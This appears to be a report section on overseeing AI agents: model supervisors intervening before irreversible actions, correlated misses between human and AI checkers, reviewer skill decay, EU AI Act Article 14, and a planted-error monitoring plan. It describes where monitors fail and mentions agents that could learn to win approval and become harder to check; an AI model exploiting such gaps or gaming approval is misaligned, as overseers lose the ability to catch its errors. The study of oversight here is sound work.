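A classifier that blocks an action does not necessarily save the task. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether language models could supervise other agents well enough to prevent failures. The agents worked in a simulated back office for an online shop, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. Before each irreversible action, the supervising model saw the run so far and could replace the action, but only once per run. It did not know whether the run would fail.

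The researchers then restored the simulation to that point, made the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. They also replayed the original action five times, because agents sometimes recover by themselves. The difference between the two success rates measures how much the supervisor helped. To get the net score, they deducted 5 points for every intervention and averaged over 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success:

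| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Gain in success in failing runs | Intervened in successful runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

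The supervisor intervened in nearly every failing run, which would count as near-perfect detection, but these interventions raised the success rate by less than half because the supervisor also had to choose the right moment and the right replacement. GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at repairing the same failures afterwards, when it saw the whole run and knew the run had failed (45.2 points). During live runs, it often intervened early by making the agent read another document, so the agent could still make the same mistake later.

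False alarms would matter more in ordinary work, where most runs succeed. If 5 per cent of runs were heading for failure, and interventions in successful runs had no effect beyond the 5-point penalty, Gemini 3.8 Flash would have a net score of about 1.7 points per run and GPT-6 Luna would score slightly below zero. Luna's result is a rough estimate based on 8 false alarms in 25 runs, but it shows how a supervisor that scores well on a test full of failures could do more harm than good in ordinary work.

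In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. An independent supervisor, such as a second model that looked for such evidence, might have caught many of these errors. The study covered only failed runs, so it does not measure how often the same search would raise false alarms in successful ones.

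### When two checkers miss the same errors

Adding a checker helps most when it catches what the others miss. Radpour argues that an AI system can do this in laboratories because it does not get tired or used to danger as people do. The projected joint miss rate of 6 per cent assumes unrelated misses, but in general the share that both miss is

M = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses. With Radpour's miss rates of 20 per cent for the person and 30 per cent for the AI, a correlation of 0.3 means that both miss 11.5 per cent of hazards, almost twice as many as with unrelated misses. If the AI also misses every hazard that the person misses, the joint figure is 20 per cent, and adding the AI has gained nothing.

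The person's misses and the AI's can become correlated because some errors are hard for everybody to catch, or because the person relaxes when the AI finds nothing. Suppose the person acts on every AI warning but, when there is no warning, catches only 40 per cent of the remaining hazards instead of 80. Together they miss 60 per cent of the 30 per cent of hazards that the AI misses, or 18 per cent of all hazards. If the person caught fewer than a third of the hazards that the AI missed, the pair would do worse than the person alone.

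Radpour expects an AI that works as a separate audit layer to avoid most of this problem. In Anthropic's experiment, however, the testers and the classifier judged separately, and their misses were still related. A second checker also adds false alarms. If two independent checkers wrongly flag 5 and 10 per cent of correct work, and a flag from either is enough to trigger a review, people will have to re-examine 14.5 per cent of the correct work.

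Gan and Gan propose a way to measure how well a person and a checker work together. If their evidence is independent and the person uses it fully, the squares of their sensitivities add up:

d′² (together) = d′² (person) + d′² (checker)

A reviewer with Ana's d′ of 1.64 and a checker with a d′ of 2.5 should together reach about 3.0. If they reach only 2.5 in tests, the reviewer is adding nothing, perhaps because the two notice the same things or because the reviewer defers to the checker. The formula assumes that the checker reports degrees of suspicion. If it reports only pass or fail, a combined d′ somewhat below 3.0 is normal.

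### Keeping people able to check

The same formula explains why a better checker can leave an organisation less prepared for the checker to fail. In Gan and Gan's model, reviewers lose some of their skill each period, and the organisation pays for practice and training to replace it. The organisation decides how much to spend by weighing the cost against the harm from missed errors. When the checker is very good, extra human skill hardly improves detection, so the organisation lets most of its reviewers' skill fade.

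The model has three versions of the organisation, which differ in how informative their checker is. All have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and all the detection rates are simulated:

| Checker | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

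If the organisation with the best checker had kept as much skill as the intermediate one, it would have detected 99.6 instead of 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker worked, but 50 instead of 21.5 per cent when the checker failed. In this model, letting the skill decline is still reasonable unless the organisation cannot tolerate missing many errors at the start of an interruption. Over a long period with some interruptions, the organisation with the best checker misses fewer errors than the one with the worst (8.8 against 15.0 per cent).

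Training after a failure may come too late. If people lose 10 per cent of their capability in each period and new training takes effect after four periods, an organisation must start with 1.37 (1/0.9³) times the capability it needs. Some industries already require regular practice for such reasons. In the United States, licensed reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licences active.

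The best real-world evidence Gan and Gan cite comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so differences in patients or reduced effort by doctors may explain some of the fall. Nobody has yet shown a similar decline among people who review agents' work.

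Mitchell and colleagues argue that this decline is already likely because agents produce more material than people can follow, supervisors stop practising the underlying work, and constant approvals wear down their attention. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success in training, later agents may become better at winning approval and harder to check. These steps are plausible, but much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who check an agent. Some of it is developers' own reports of losing concentration.

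Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine only returns results, while an agent asks people to authorise actions. They accept that better tools would help but doubt that tools alone can solve fatigue or a lack of expertise, so their remedies include breaks, job rotation, and regular practice without AI.

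These remedies take time, which delegation is meant to save. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Reading everything would therefore use up much of the time that delegation saves. However, reading a random 5 per cent of the output would take someone with a 40-hour week about an hour.

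### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret a system's output, intervene, and override or disregard the output. Under the article, overseers should also stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

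Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk rules, including Article 14, would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Anyone who has to comply should check the dates in the current consolidated text.

Article 14 does not set a minimum detection rate for human overseers or require anyone to measure their actual rate. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should maintain their competence when AI does the routine work. An organisation could therefore warn its staff about automation bias and give them a stop button without learning what share of errors they catch. Vicente and Matute's third experiment is a reason to doubt that awareness alone is enough.

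### A monitoring plan

An organisation can compare perceived and actual error rates by testing its own reviewers. Suppose a team's coding agents submit 4,000 changes in a quarter. Before the quarter begins, each reviewer writes down what percentage of changes they expect to be wrong and what percentage of those errors they expect to catch. The average answers are 2% and 90%.

During the quarter, someone outside the team mixes in 100 faulty changes, modelled on real defects from past work, and 100 changes that independent reviewers have confirmed to be correct. The correct ones keep reviewers from assuming that anything unfamiliar is a planted error. The system marks all 200 without showing reviewers the marks, and stops the changes from reaching the product. They add 5 per cent to the workload. Gan and Gan calculate that a test of this size measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25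 for someone like Ana.

The reviewers flag 62 of the planted errors and 3 of the correct changes, so their detection rate is 62 per cent (95 per cent interval 52 to 71) and their false-alarm rate is 3 per cent (1 to 8). They also flag 214 of the 4,000 ordinary changes, and an auditor confirms that 100 of those are wrong. The auditor then examines a random 300 of the 3,786 approved changes, without knowing who approved them, and finds 8 errors, which suggests about 101 errors among all the approved changes. The agents' error rate is about 5 per cent, and the reviewers' detection rate on real errors is about 50 per cent (34 to 66).

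The difference between 62 and 50 per cent could be due to chance. If it persists, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot. The team should then estimate the detection rate from the audit and use the planted errors to see whether that rate is rising or falling.

The reviewers then see these results beside their own predictions. They predicted that the agents would make two errors in 100 changes, but the agents make about five. They also expected to catch nine errors in ten, but they catch five or six, and about 3 per cent of the changes they approve are still wrong. This last figure is the most useful for deciding whether an approved change needs another look.

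The team can also run its automated reviewer on the same 100 planted errors. If it catches 80, and its misses are independent of the human reviewers' misses, about 8 errors should be missed by both. If both miss the same 14, they share a weakness, and the team can look for what those errors have in common. Hiding the automated reviewer's comments on some of the planted errors would show how well people catch errors without its help.

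Individual parts of this plan have some support, but nobody has tested the whole:

| Part | What researchers have tested | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Airport screeners who found more of them also found more real prohibited items | That planted software defects predict detection of real ones |
| Known-correct items | Radiologists' false alarms on cancer-free mammograms | That code reviewers treat inserted changes like ordinary ones |
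| Random audit | The sampling method is standard | That the auditor finds nearly all the remaining errors |
| Feedback | People caught more silent defects after seeing earlier results, though practice may explain this | That measured rates correct reviewers' beliefs and keep detection high |

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring of this kind is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job. The figures would also be too imprecise for judging individuals. With five reviewers, each would see only about 20 planted errors, and someone who caught 12 could have a true detection rate anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent. A missed error is better treated as a reason for a break or more training.

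The team could test whether feedback improves detection by giving the results to only half of its reviewers at first. It would need about 170 planted errors in each half to have a good chance of noticing a rise in detection from 50 to 65 per cent. Planting 50 errors per half each quarter, it would take most of a year to reach that number.
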